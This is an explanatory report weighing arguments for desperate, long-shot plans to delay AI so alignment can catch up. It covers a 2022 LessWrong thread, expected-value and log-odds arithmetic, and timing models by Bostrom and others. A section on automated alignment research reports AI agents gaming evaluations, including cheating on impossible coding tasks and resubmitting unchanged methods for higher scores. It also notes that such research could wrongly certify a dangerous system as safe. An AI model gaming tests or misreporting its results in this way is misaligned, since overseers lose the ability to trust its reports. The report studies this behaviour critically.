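# Desperate measures to buy time for AI alignment: the argument for long shots and the expected-value objections

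## The argument and its terms

Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to end in catastrophe argue that almost any plan that might delay it is worth trying, even if the plan is illegal, endangers others or will very probably fail. They reason that extra years could let researchers solve the technical problem of alignment or let governments agree to stop AI development, and that people who are otherwise doomed lose little by gambling. Opponents, some of whom are just as pessimistic about AI, reply that a failed gamble can destroy any remaining chance of avoiding catastrophe.

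Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes it as steering the goals, drives and values of systems that could think and plan better than the sharpest human minds. Most of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and any more capable systems that follow it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, uses the term in a much less demanding sense. In *AGI Ruin* he asks only for a method that gives a significant chance of there being any survivors.

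### Why some expect catastrophe, and why time matters

A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's posts gave the pessimistic case in five short steps. Somebody will build a machine mind. Either that mind becomes overwhelmingly powerful, or it does not and its builders can try again. An overwhelmingly powerful mind will do whatever it wants. Nobody knows how to build a mind that wants some specific thing, and nobody knows what it ought to want. On this view, catastrophe is the default outcome of continued development. The second step matters to the question of delay because a harmless failure does not remove the risk, which returns with the next attempt.

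Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares later made the claim in a book. According to Phi/AI's *How metaphysical beliefs shape critical aspects of AI*, they hold that humanity faces extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything close to current technology, and they mean this literally, though they don't consider it certain.

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* rejects Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with computer security because a system in training does not face adversaries to the extent that a computer network does. It offers raising children as a closer comparison. It also rejects the comparison with rocketry, because engineers can often swap the components of a machine-learning system without changing what it does, whereas changing a part can make a rocket fail. These objections weaken the analogies that make disaster look nearly certain, but the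 risk could still be substantial even if all of them are correct. According to a colleague of Yudkowsky's, most people who work full-time on alignment think doom is far less likely than he does.

Alignment research proceeds alongside the building of more capable AI, and it has to succeed before the systems become dangerous. Buying time means postponing dangerous AI so that alignment research or political agreement can catch up. The benefit depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with it. One old proposal was to delay all significant AI efforts for decades, until a generation of genetically selected geniuses had grown up to work on alignment. Yudkowsky considered a much shorter delay in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, where he expected that if a few cooperating projects held back, somebody else would build AGI "3 months or 2 years later".

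### The exchange of April 2022

On April 1, 2022, Lawfare recounts, Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard", and that survival was unattainable. The post appeared on LessWrong, a site where people have long debated the risks of AI, and drew more than 500 comments.

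One reader asked what anyone could do to help, apart from independent alignment research. A pseudonymous user, rank-biserial, replied by asking about "Hail Mary" strategies that people had earlier discarded as too risky, and added that a cornered rat should always fight (*All of rank-biserial's Comments + Replies*). The term "Hail Mary" comes from American football, where it means a very long, desperate forward pass with an exceptionally small chance of reaching a teammate. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* uses it for a different idea, which one reader took to be a likely small win.) A plainer term for a plan that its own backers expect to fail is "long shot".

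The first reply asked whether these strategies have significant downsides if they fail. Its writer was happier with Hail Marys that "don't explode when the passes fail" and so take away the hope that remained. Most of them do have such downsides, rank-biserial conceded, but widespread propaganda might still get enough people to act together. Another user wanted to know what they were supposed to coordinate on. The answer had four parts:

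- a cartel among developers, so that AI capabilities would not become a race to the bottom
- an indefinite halt to semiconductor supply chains
- shunning and sanctions for people who research AI capabilities, on the model of the norm against editing the genes of human embryos
- a deliberate reversal of several years of progress in computer chips.

Yudkowsky then asked whether rank-biserial thought an attempt at this would succeed and save the world. Rank-biserial replied that these were all strategies to buy time, so that alignment work would have "more exposure to miracle-risk", meaning more time in which an unforeseen solution might turn up. Yudkowsky asked how likely the strategies were to work, and how likely the world was to survive even if they gained it another three or six years. Rank-biserial reported being "not well calibrated on sub 1% probabilities" and said the odds were low.

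Yudkowsky asked about two separate chances, and the reply gave one loose figure for both. Separating them makes a large difference. If a plan has a 1% chance of producing the delay, and the delay then has a 1% chance of saving a world that would otherwise be lost, the plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving the world.

rank-biserial then proposed using brain stimulation and drugs to drive researchers harder, which would speed up alignment research without changing the pace of AI. The respondent returned to the original objection, asking whether the plan was to do the bad thing and then, almost certainly, have everybody die even if it worked. The respondent also advised against damaging the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for the first sign of an unexpected opportunity. Such damage is one concrete way a failed plan can lower the odds, because the same small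 group of people would have to exploit any better opportunity that came later.

Yudkowsky did not reject plans just because they were unlikely to work. When rank-biserial brought up enhancing human abilities, Yudkowsky doubted that there would be time but favoured starting anyway. Since he supported a long shot that would do little damage, the disagreement in the thread was mainly about damage.

Two further comments show how differently people can judge the same plan. In one, rank-biserial proposed adopting strategies that violate deontology (moral rules that hold whatever the consequences) if they offer, say, "+1e-5 odds of success", or one in 100,000. A reply asked whether this meant an addition to the probability of survival or to its log odds, and recalled Yudkowsky's view that most people misjudge such small quantities and often get even the sign wrong. In the other, rank-biserial imagined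 that a third world war would be a great thing because the two sides would wreck each other's computing capacity and divert their technical talent to fighting. Someone answered that a war would more likely make governments notice AI and spend trillions of dollars racing each other to build it, so that everyone would die sooner. Neither offered evidence, but the second prediction is at least as plausible as the first, and if it is right, the plan would speed up AI development instead of slowing it.

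The thread is informal, and rank-biserial is one anonymous user. Other users voted two of these comments below zero. Rank-biserial was also not wholly convinced of the case for doom, and in answer to another question on the site called the step from "unaligned" to "does something horrible to humans" weak. The exchange is useful because an advocate and his critics state the whole argument and the main objections in a few lines.

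### The premises

Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. Catastrophe from advanced AI is likely if things go on as they are.
2. Delay raises the survival chance, meaning the probability that humanity avoids an AI catastrophe.
3. The plan has some chance of causing delay.
4. The stakes are vast, since they include the lives of everyone now alive and perhaps of everyone who would come after.
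5. Little is lost if the plan fails.

The conclusion is that the plan is worth trying, even at very poor odds.

The possible gain depends on premises 2 and 3. However desperate the situation, a plan gains nothing if it cannot cause delay or if nothing useful happens during the delay. Premise 1 explains why anyone would consider the plan. It also lends support to premise 5, because someone who already expects to die seems to have little to protect, so it is easy to infer premise 5 from premise 1. But someone who thinks catastrophe is, say, 70% likely still has a 30% chance of survival that a bad plan could reduce. One commenter under the April 2022 post held roughly that view.

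Premise 4 supports the argument less than it appears to. If survival is enormously valuable, a small rise in the chance of survival is very good, and a fall of the same size is equally bad. Raising the stakes therefore doesn't change whether a plan raises or lowers that chance. The size of the stakes matters only when one weighs a plan's effect on survival against something else, such as money or harm to particular people.

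People who make the argument sometimes say that the chance of survival is small if we try and zero if we do not. Yudkowsky has said that buyers of lottery tickets tell him the same thing, and that in his experience the remark usually lets people avoid facing the flaws in an undeveloped plan. A lottery ticket also costs a known and trivial sum, whereas the harm from a failed attempt to delay AI is one of the main points in dispute. The chance of survival without the plan is zero only if no other approach could work, and *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky's post, proposes planning around such unlikely ways of winning. A desperate plan can interfere with these other approaches.

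### Counting gains and losses

People usually weigh a gamble by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Nobody in the 2022 exchange wrote this sum out, so this report adds a version below to make the competing claims comparable. The numbers in it are illustrations, not estimates.

**Net change in survival chance = q × v − (1 − q) × h**

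Here *q* is the chance that the plan works, meaning that it causes the intended delay. *v* is the gain in survival chance from that delay, and *h* is the loss in survival chance if the plan fails, both in percentage points.

Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of working and the delay would raise the chance of survival by 2 percentage points. The first term is then 0.01 × 2, or 0.02 points. Because the plan has a 99% chance of failing, it does net harm if failure lowers the chance of survival by more than about 0.0202 points, or roughly one chance in 5,000. If failure lowered it by 0.05 points, which most people would call "little", the net change would be 0.02 − 0.99 × 0.05, a fall of almost 0.03 points.

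The margin shrinks quickly as the odds get longer. With *v* held at 2 points:

| Chance that the plan works (q) | Largest loss on failure before the plan does net harm (h) | How many times larger than h the gain v must be |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 1 |
| 10% | 0.22 points | 9 |
| 1% | 0.0202 points | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 points | 999 |
| 0.001% | 0.00002 points | 99,999 |

Premise 5 is therefore too loose. The loss must be small compared with *q* × *v*, which is tiny for a long shot. The advocate of a plan with a 0.1% chance of working has to show that the loss from failure would be less than a thousandth of the gain from success, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure political or reputational damage that precisely.

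A plan can succeed in causing delay and still do damage, for instance by setting off an arms race, and this damage lowers *v*. If the damage is bad enough, *v* is negative, as it would be for the world war if the sceptical reply were right. *h* covers every way that failure lowers the survival chance, including the loss of work that the same people could otherwise have done. It can also be negative, because a failed campaign may leave behind better-informed officials who do useful things later. The formula has terms only for success and failure, but real plans often produce part of the delay, which can be handled by adding a term for each outcome.

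The formula leaves out harm to people, which has to be counted separately. A plan that was certain to injure or kill people could still have a positive net change if it slightly raised the chance of survival. One commenter in the 2022 thread noted that many ways of slowing technology would make human lives much worse or fewer, and thought this worth considering if it saved the whole future, but much more obviously not worth it for three more years. A positive net change is therefore not enough to show that a plan is right, though a negative one is more decisive because the plan then fails by its backers' own standard.

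### Drastic, unilateral and improbable plans

Discussions of desperate measures tend to conflate three properties, though a plan can have one without the others. A plan is drastic if it breaks laws or ordinary moral rules, or does serious harm if it fails. It is unilateral if one person, company or state carries it out without the agreement of the others affected. It is a long shot if it is unlikely to succeed.

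Another suggestion from the 2022 thread was improbable but not drastic. A commenter proposed standing for election in a small district, and then in larger and larger ones, until every democratic country supported the cause. He allowed eight years for the whole plan and at most four months for a trial in one or two districts. The plan's *q* is tiny, but its *h* is probably close to zero because it is lawful and depends on the consent of voters. It might therefore pass a test that a more likely but more dangerous plan would fail.

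The other properties can also occur separately. A researcher who resigns from an AI company in protest acts unilaterally, but lawfully and with little danger to others. A treaty among the major powers to close down chip production would need wide agreement, and it could still do great harm to people who depend on the industry. A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project would be acting drastically and unilaterally, but it might well have good odds of causing some delay. The doubt would then be about how much that delay was worth and how the rival would respond.

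## What a delay would be worth

The worth of a plan to delay AI depends on *v*, the increase in the chance of survival that the extra time brings. For the delay to raise that chance, researchers have to find a method of alignment or governments have to reach an agreement in that time, and developers then have to act on the result.

### The 2022 case for buying time

In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez made a detailed case for delay. They had previously urged nearly every technical person they met to work on alignment itself, but they changed their minds. Their proposals were lawful and mild: talks and conferences with staff of AI companies, papers that demonstrate predicted failures in real systems, and tests that would lead a company to hold back a dangerous model. But most of their reasons for wanting an extra year apply no matter how someone gains it.

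The first reason is that a delay gives the whole field more time, so a researcher who delays AGI by a year adds a year of everyone's alignment work rather than just their own. One reader of the post calculated that, in a field of 300 people, an average member who spent a year delaying AGI would match the value of a year's research by gaining a three-hundredth of a year, or about 29 hours. Another reader doubted that this was as easy as it sounds, since perhaps 30,000 people were pushing AI forward. Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality, though they were already revising the calculation.

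The extra year also goes to the best researchers, who they thought could plausibly be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. A median researcher might therefore do more good by buying time for them than by competing with them as a researcher.

They assumed that AGI was likely to arrive in 5 to 15 years, that alignment was hard, and that existing approaches would probably fail. They therefore recommended that 40 to 60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, up from about 20% at the time. They also recommended that 20 to 40% of the people who recruit and organise for the field do so, up from about 10%.

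They also listed eight objections and answered each.

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Clumsy approaches to AI companies do harm | True, so people with technical knowledge and good judgement should make them |
| Companies think they are in a race and will not slow down | Shared worry and more trust between companies could weaken the race |
| Companies already care about safety and lack only solutions | Some staff do not care, and companies could still publish less of their work |
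| Slowing the careful companies lets a careless one get there first | The careful ones probably lead by more than six months, and some measures slow everybody |
| Nobody can actually buy time | There is a lot that nobody has tried |
| People solve problems by working on them, not by putting them off | Those with promising ideas should carry on, and the delay helps them too |
| Too many people may switch | The field leans so far towards technical work that this is unlikely |
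| Campaigning for specific claims is a bad way to find the truth | The main claims have good support, and outreach would expose any mistakes |

Larsen considers the fourth objection the strongest. If only careful developers are delayed, somebody is more likely to find an alignment solution in time, but whoever builds AGI is less likely to use it. Larsen and his co-authors accepted this trade-off because they thought most of the danger came from having no solution at all. The trade-off gets worse the faster other developers replace the one that has slowed down.

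The commenter habryka considered buying time one of the best uses of his own life, but he expected the advice to make the world a lot worse if more people followed it. He thought that telling people how powerful and dangerous AGI will be mostly makes them want to help build it, so that they have a say in its use. If he is right, some attempts to delay AGI would speed it up.

### Early years and late years

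Larsen and colleagues argue that a year gained just before AGI arrives is worth more than a year gained now, because by then the field will have more researchers, a better understanding of the problem, knowledge of which designs developers are using, and capable AI assistants. They thought a year of research with such assistants might plausibly be worth five to ten times as much as a year in 2022. A test that catches a dangerous model just before its release buys this kind of time. Slowing progress in general buys the same number of months, but researchers would spend them without the assistants or knowledge of the final design.

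In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also values late time more than early time, although he worries far more than they do about superintelligence arriving too late. He expects moderate safety progress until AGI exists and then a burst, because researchers can then study the real system. In his model, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first three or four months after AGI exists, by 25% a year for the next twelve months, and more slowly after that. With AGI five years away and an initial risk of 20%, the best policy in one version of the model is to reach AGI as fast as possible and then wait 1.3 years before deploying it. The advice to hurry depends on these rates, which are assumptions.

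The greater value of late years counts against most drastic plans, which aim to stop AGI from arriving and so would gain early years. Late years come mainly from developers who already have a dangerous system and agree not to use it, and a drastic plan by outsiders may well make those developers less willing to listen.

Time gained early could be worth very little if nobody can make progress without dangerous systems to experiment on. In one online exchange, an opponent of slowing down pointed out that nobody invented jet engines until many generations of aircraft had been built. Another participant replied that Enrico Fermi thought of control rods before he built the first nuclear reactor, but still would not have been surprised if 90% of useful safety work had to wait until the last moments. If that is right, an early delay gives researchers more time only for the other 10%, but this may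 include slow conceptual work that they cannot rush at the end.

### Two models of progress

The case for a short delay depends on how researchers arrive at a solution. Suppose first that each year of research has a 2% chance of producing one, regardless of earlier years. The chance of at least one success in *n* years is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 5.9% for three years and 11.4% for six. This model is roughly what rank-biserial calls "miracle-risk".

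Suppose the problem needs thirty years of sequential work, in which each step depends on the one before, so hiring more people does not shorten it. If AGI is due in ten years, a three-year delay gives researchers only thirteen of the thirty years they need, and everyone is as badly off as they would have been without the delay.

The table shows how many percentage points a delay adds to the chance of having a solution in time. The third column is lower than the second because researchers may already have succeeded during the ten years.

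| Length of delay | 2% a year, AGI due now | 2% a year, AGI due in ten years | Thirty sequential years, AGI due in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.9 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 6 years | 11.4 | 9.3 | 0 |
| 20 years | 33.2 | 27.2 | 100 |

In both models, a delay of *d* years raises the chance of a solution by *F*(*T* + *d*) − *F*(*T*), where *F*(*t*) is the probability that *t* years of research are enough and *T* is the number of years until AGI would otherwise arrive. This difference is the probability that the last necessary result comes during the added years. Someone who thinks the two models are equally likely and expects AGI in ten years should expect a three-year delay to raise the chance of a solution by 2.4 percentage points.

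Larsen and colleagues mention sequential research, in which each step depends on the last, as a reason to buy time. It is a good reason to prefer delay to recruitment. But if the research is sequential, a short delay is nearly useless unless the field is close to finishing. A three-year delay may still have some value as the first of several that could add up to a long one, but its backers would then have to show that further delays are likely to follow.

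Developers would also have to use the solution. Larsen and colleagues estimated that if OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI within a few years, the chance of it using any one of a set of proposed safety measures would be about 20%. If the same figure held for a full solution, the 5.9 points for a three-year delay would shrink to about 1.2.

These differences change how much a long shot can lower the survival chance on failure and still break even in expectation. For a plan with a 1% chance of causing the delay, the limit is about 0.06 points if *v* is 5.9 points, and about 0.012 points if *v* is 1.2. If the sequential model is right, the limit is zero.

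### Alignment research by AI systems

In 2022 Larsen and colleagues could only guess how much AI assistants would add. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) have since measured part of it in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known failures in smaller models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Five agents worked on each failure. Each agent had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, check the scores and try again. The rules disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

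The best methods reduced all ten failures, improved scores on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

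In another trial, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8. It raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. This trial is closer to the situation that matters, in which researchers use one generation of AI to align the next.

Late time does seem to have become more valuable for failures that a test can score. A few agents can now try more methods in two days than a small team could in months. This is much less clear for the failures most likely to cause a catastrophe. Some of them have no test, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Others may appear only when a system works by itself for days, so each experiment takes far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly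 than capability.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Someone has to decide how well good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in the world, and how much many reassuring results prove when they all rest on the same assumptions. People judge such questions badly, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but here they might come to light only after somebody has deployed the system.

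Some of the weaknesses are already visible. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2025 work on AI systems producing convincing but false mathematical proofs, and a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. They caught the cheating because they had fixed rules and could read the agents' code and reasoning. Nobody has a comparable check on a broad judgement that a new system is safe, and a false judgement could bring the launch forward and make *v* negative.

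AI labour could also change the sequential model. If agents could do each step ten times as fast, thirty years of work would fit into three, and an otherwise useless three-year delay at the end would be decisive. The experiments so far do not show that agents can do this, since they consist of many short trials rather than a long chain of dependent ideas. They do suggest that in a useful delay, developers would stop building stronger systems and let researchers keep using the existing ones. A plan that shut down the computers would stop both the development and the research.

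### Deaths and dangers while waiting

Delay has downsides even when it works as intended. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, which is about 62 million a year. If advanced AI went well, it might cure many diseases and slow or reverse ageing, though it would not save everyone immediately. People who die or fall ill during a delay miss the chance to benefit.

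During a delay, other catastrophes could happen that a well-aligned AI might have helped prevent, such as a major war or an engineered pandemic. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares this yearly background danger with the one-time risk of launching AGI. Waiting makes sense as long as safety improves proportionally faster than the background danger accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that other catastrophes have a 0.2% chance of ending humanity each year. Three years of waiting then reduces whatever chance humanity had by about 0.6%. For a pessimist who puts that chance at 10%, the loss is 0.06 percentage points, which is small beside the 5.9 points gained in the lottery model, but in the sequential model nothing offsets it.

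Bostrom's 2026 paper is mainly about the first cost, and it counts only people who are alive now. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if it succeeds. The second figure is the life expectancy of someone whose yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these figures, an immediate launch lengthens the average life unless the chance of annihilation is above 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if success added only 20 years.

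The choice is rarely between now and never, so he also asks how long to wait. To benefit, a person has to live until the launch and then survive it. Each year of waiting carries a 2.5% chance of dying first, while safety work reduces the risk of the launch by some fraction. In the simplest version it is best to launch once that risk has fallen to

**(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m₁* is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the resulting waits, some of which appear below. The columns show the risk if the launch took place today.

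| Yearly fall in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

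By Bostrom's reasoning, anyone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should wait for years, provided that safety work is making some progress. Many readers nonetheless took his paper, whose slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", as an argument for speed. The lottery model has the same mathematical form as Bostrom's, with the risk falling by 2% a year. If catastrophe is certain at the start, his formula gives a wait of about 31 years and a launch when the risk is still 54%. Few people worried about extinction would accept a risk that high, which results from counting only the present generation and valuing each of its extra years equally.

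The model also implies that the old and the sick should want AI sooner than the young do. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. He and Bostrom may disagree more about the size of the risk than about how to value a life.

### Counting future people

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) had a very different emphasis, and counted everyone who might live in the future as well as people alive now. He later summarized it as showing that even very long delays to technology can in theory be best if they lower the risk of extinction. For example, if a good future would last a billion years, a three-year delay gives up three billionths of it, and an equally small rise in the chance of reaching that future makes up for the loss.

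The two papers are compatible because they answer different questions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not call the view that considers only existing people correct, or endorse it all things considered, but he thought it could be one part of a more plausible view.

Advocates of desperate measures tend to appeal both to all future generations and to people now alive. When they appeal to future generations, they can treat the losses from waiting as negligible, but they still have to show that the delay raises the chance of survival at all. When they appeal to people now alive, they have to count those who would die during the delay and whom a successful AI might have saved.

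In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) examines when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends largely on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already well off.

How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value. Suppose that AI raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and that welfare starts at 6 units. If each year's growth always adds 0.1 units, the planner at first gains 0.1 a year against an expected loss of 0.06 (1% of 6). The two become equal when welfare reaches 10, after 40 years and a total extinction risk of 33%. If instead each doubling of income adds half as much welfare as the doubling before,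 the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. People who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives to become richer. But Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk rises greatly when Jones's model allows AI to reduce mortality.

The yearly risk in this model never falls, so a pause before starting would not improve safety. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model so that a pause can make AI safer. A coding error affected the original results on pauses. Houlden released corrected code in August 2025, and in the corrected results some pause is best in certain cases. Here too, a pause is worthwhile only because of the safety work that people do during it.

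A delay that only postpones the catastrophe still gives people some more years of life. The commenter who in April 2022 would consider a great sacrifice for the whole future, but not for three years, had this in mind. The same person remarked that destroying the world's computers looks like a plain loss to someone thinking of humanity's long future, but not to someone who expects only about ten more years. For the second person, three extra years are a large gain, unless the plan that provides them makes all thirteen much worse.

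## The claim that there is nothing left to lose

The premise that little is lost if a plan fails seems most plausible to people who think humanity is already doomed. In a series of imagined questions and answers in an April 2022 post, Yudkowsky has a reader with a clever scheme for saving the world ask whether to act as if it will work, because if the objections to it are correct, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky answers no. He was one of the most pessimistic people in the field, so his answer doesn't depend on humanity having good prospects.

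### Log odds and "dignity"

Yudkowsky advised people who shared his pessimism to stop fixing their hopes on survival and to aim at "dignity", which he measured in log odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. If *p* is the survival chance, the log odds in base 2 are

**log₂(p / (1 − p))**

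Doubling the odds adds one unit, or bit, and halving them takes one away.

| Survival chance | Log odds, in bits | Chance after gaining one bit | Chance after losing one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18.2% | 5.3% |
| 1% | −6.6 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.05% |

On the log scale, a project that doubles a very low chance of survival gains a full bit, though the project seems pointless because, as Yudkowsky put it, survival only goes "from 0% to 0%". A fall from 0.1% to 0.05% loses as many bits as a fall from 50% to 33%, so by this measure even people in a desperate position have something to lose.

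The purpose of changing the goal is partly psychological. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* points out that people who see no decent chance of reaching a goal often do nothing. They could cheer themselves up by believing that one of their plans makes survival likely, but they would draw further conclusions from that false belief, and their other predictions and decisions about AI would get worse. Changing the goal is also risky, but it leaves their beliefs about the world unchanged.

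Log odds can mislead people who use them to judge gambles. One reader of Yudkowsky's post compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss is better, since it averages 0.55%. But its average log odds are those of a 0.32% chance, so anyone trying to maximize average log odds would turn it down. Yudkowsky replied that in the long run people should try to maximize probability itself, and that log odds are a guide to individual moves while many more remain. He compared this to a gambler who refuses a 51% chance of doubling his money against a 49% chance of bankruptcy because he expects to make more bets. A desperate plan can resemble that bet, because a bad enough failure prevents people from using later opportunities, but the comparison fails if there will be none.

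*Success without dignity* rejects the premise that humanity is stuck at the bottom of the curve. It argues that luck could be enough, and that things could go in many different ways, which is when extra effort does the most good. The table shows that one bit raises a 50% chance by almost 17 percentage points and a 0.1% chance by a tenth of a point. Yudkowsky accepts this reasoning and says he fought hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%. But a mistake also does the most damage near 50%, so anyone less pessimistic than he is should be more careful about reckless plans.

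### Four replies to the person with a clever scheme

The imagined reader tries again, now arguing from expected utility that all of humanity's prospects lie in the worlds where the scheme is feasible, so people should plan as if they lived in one of those. This amounts to setting *q*, the chance that the plan works, to 100% in the formula for the net change in survival chance. The term for the loss on failure then disappears, and any plan that would do good if it worked looks worth trying.

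Yudkowsky's most basic reply is that if humanity survives, he expects it will be because people kept working on the problem as they believed it really was until something unforeseen made it easier, and then had the resources and judgement to take advantage. Some stroke of luck is much more likely than the particular one a given scheme needs. In an earlier discussion, he gave the example of building a group of trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning projects without publishing the results. Such a group would be useful whatever opportunity appeared, whereas a desperate scheme helps only if its own assumption holds, and it may use up people and trust that a different opportunity would require. The reply is weaker if there are very few ways to survive, because general preparation may then not help with any of them.

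Convenient assumptions also pile up. Each time people meet an unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true and may as well assume that it is false. Yudkowsky thinks that if there were a sound argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once, and that people who reason this way rarely keep count. Suppose a plan for delay assumes that:

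- the public will become alarmed
- its government will act
- other governments will follow
- developers will obey the new rules
- researchers will solve alignment in the time gained.

If a plan depends on five assumptions and each has a 20% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125. With one such assumption, the plan breaks even if the gain from success is four times the loss from failure. With five, the gain has to be 3,124 times the loss. The multiplication is correct only if each 20% is the chance that an assumption holds given that the earlier ones do. If one government's action made it very likely that others would follow, the chance of all five holding would be higher.

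Yudkowsky also expects plans in an untested field to work far less often than they seem likely to. He would give a scheme for aligning AGI that looked certain to succeed, even to him, perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and one that looked 40% likely no chance at all. He expects this because nobody has done it before, the target is small, some of the forces involved work against the people trying to control them, and nobody can fully test a solution in advance. He offers no record of past plans to support the two figures, so they are best read as a rule of thumb. They also concern alignment, and a plan that only has to slow AI down has an easier target. But people who are wrong about whether a plan will work are likely to be wrong about its side effects too. Yudkowsky observes that when engineers misunderstand rocketry, the rocket usually explodes sooner than they expected rather than flying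 straight on half the fuel.

Yudkowsky's fourth reply is that such schemes usually do active harm because of how people arrive at them. Someone who answers every objection with "otherwise we're all doomed anyway" has discarded the warnings that would have shown the plan to be dangerous. Even a harmless scheme takes money and attention from efforts that might put people in a position to use an unexpected opportunity. He gives no examples of the harm. How much is lost to a harmless scheme also depends on who is involved. Little is lost if a person who would otherwise do nothing spends a year on a hopeless but lawful campaign, but much more is lost if the plan occupies one of the few people who could make progress on alignment.

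### Hopeless worlds and hopeful ones

A low chance of survival can mean that the prospects are equally poor in every possible world, or that most possible worlds have no chance and a few have a good one. People who say they have nothing to lose usually overlook the second possibility. The numbers in the example below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that 90% of possible worlds are hopeless and the other 10% have a 50% chance of survival, so the overall chance is 5%. A drastic plan has a 1% chance of working, and success would add 5 percentage points to the overall chance. The expected gain is 0.01 × 5, or 0.05 points. If the plan fails, it changes nothing in the hopeless worlds, but it lowers the chance of survival in the hopeful ones from 50% to 49%. The expected loss is 0.99 × 0.10 × 1, or about 0.1 points, which is about twice the expected gain.

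There is nothing left to lose if the situation is already hopeless, but people have to choose a plan without knowing whether it is. Yudkowsky's own colleagues disagreed about how likely catastrophe was. One of them reported that five MIRI researchers, surveyed about a year before the April 2022 post, put the chance at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. He warned that so small a sample might not be typical. But these researchers worked for one of the most pessimistic organisations in the field, and their estimates still left a 2% to 34% chance of survival.

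Greater pessimism makes the gamble better only if success would help in worlds that are otherwise hopeless. In the table, failure always lowers the chance of survival in each hopeful world by one point. The third column shows the result if success helps only the hopeful worlds, raising their chance of survival from 50% to 100%. The fourth shows the result if success adds 5 points to the overall chance of survival however few hopeful worlds there are, so it must also save some of the otherwise hopeless worlds.

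| Share of worlds that are hopeful | Expected loss, in points | Net change if success helps only hopeful worlds | Net change if success always adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.099 | −0.049 | −0.049 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.0049 | +0.040 |
| 0.1% | 0.00099 | −0.00049 | +0.049 |

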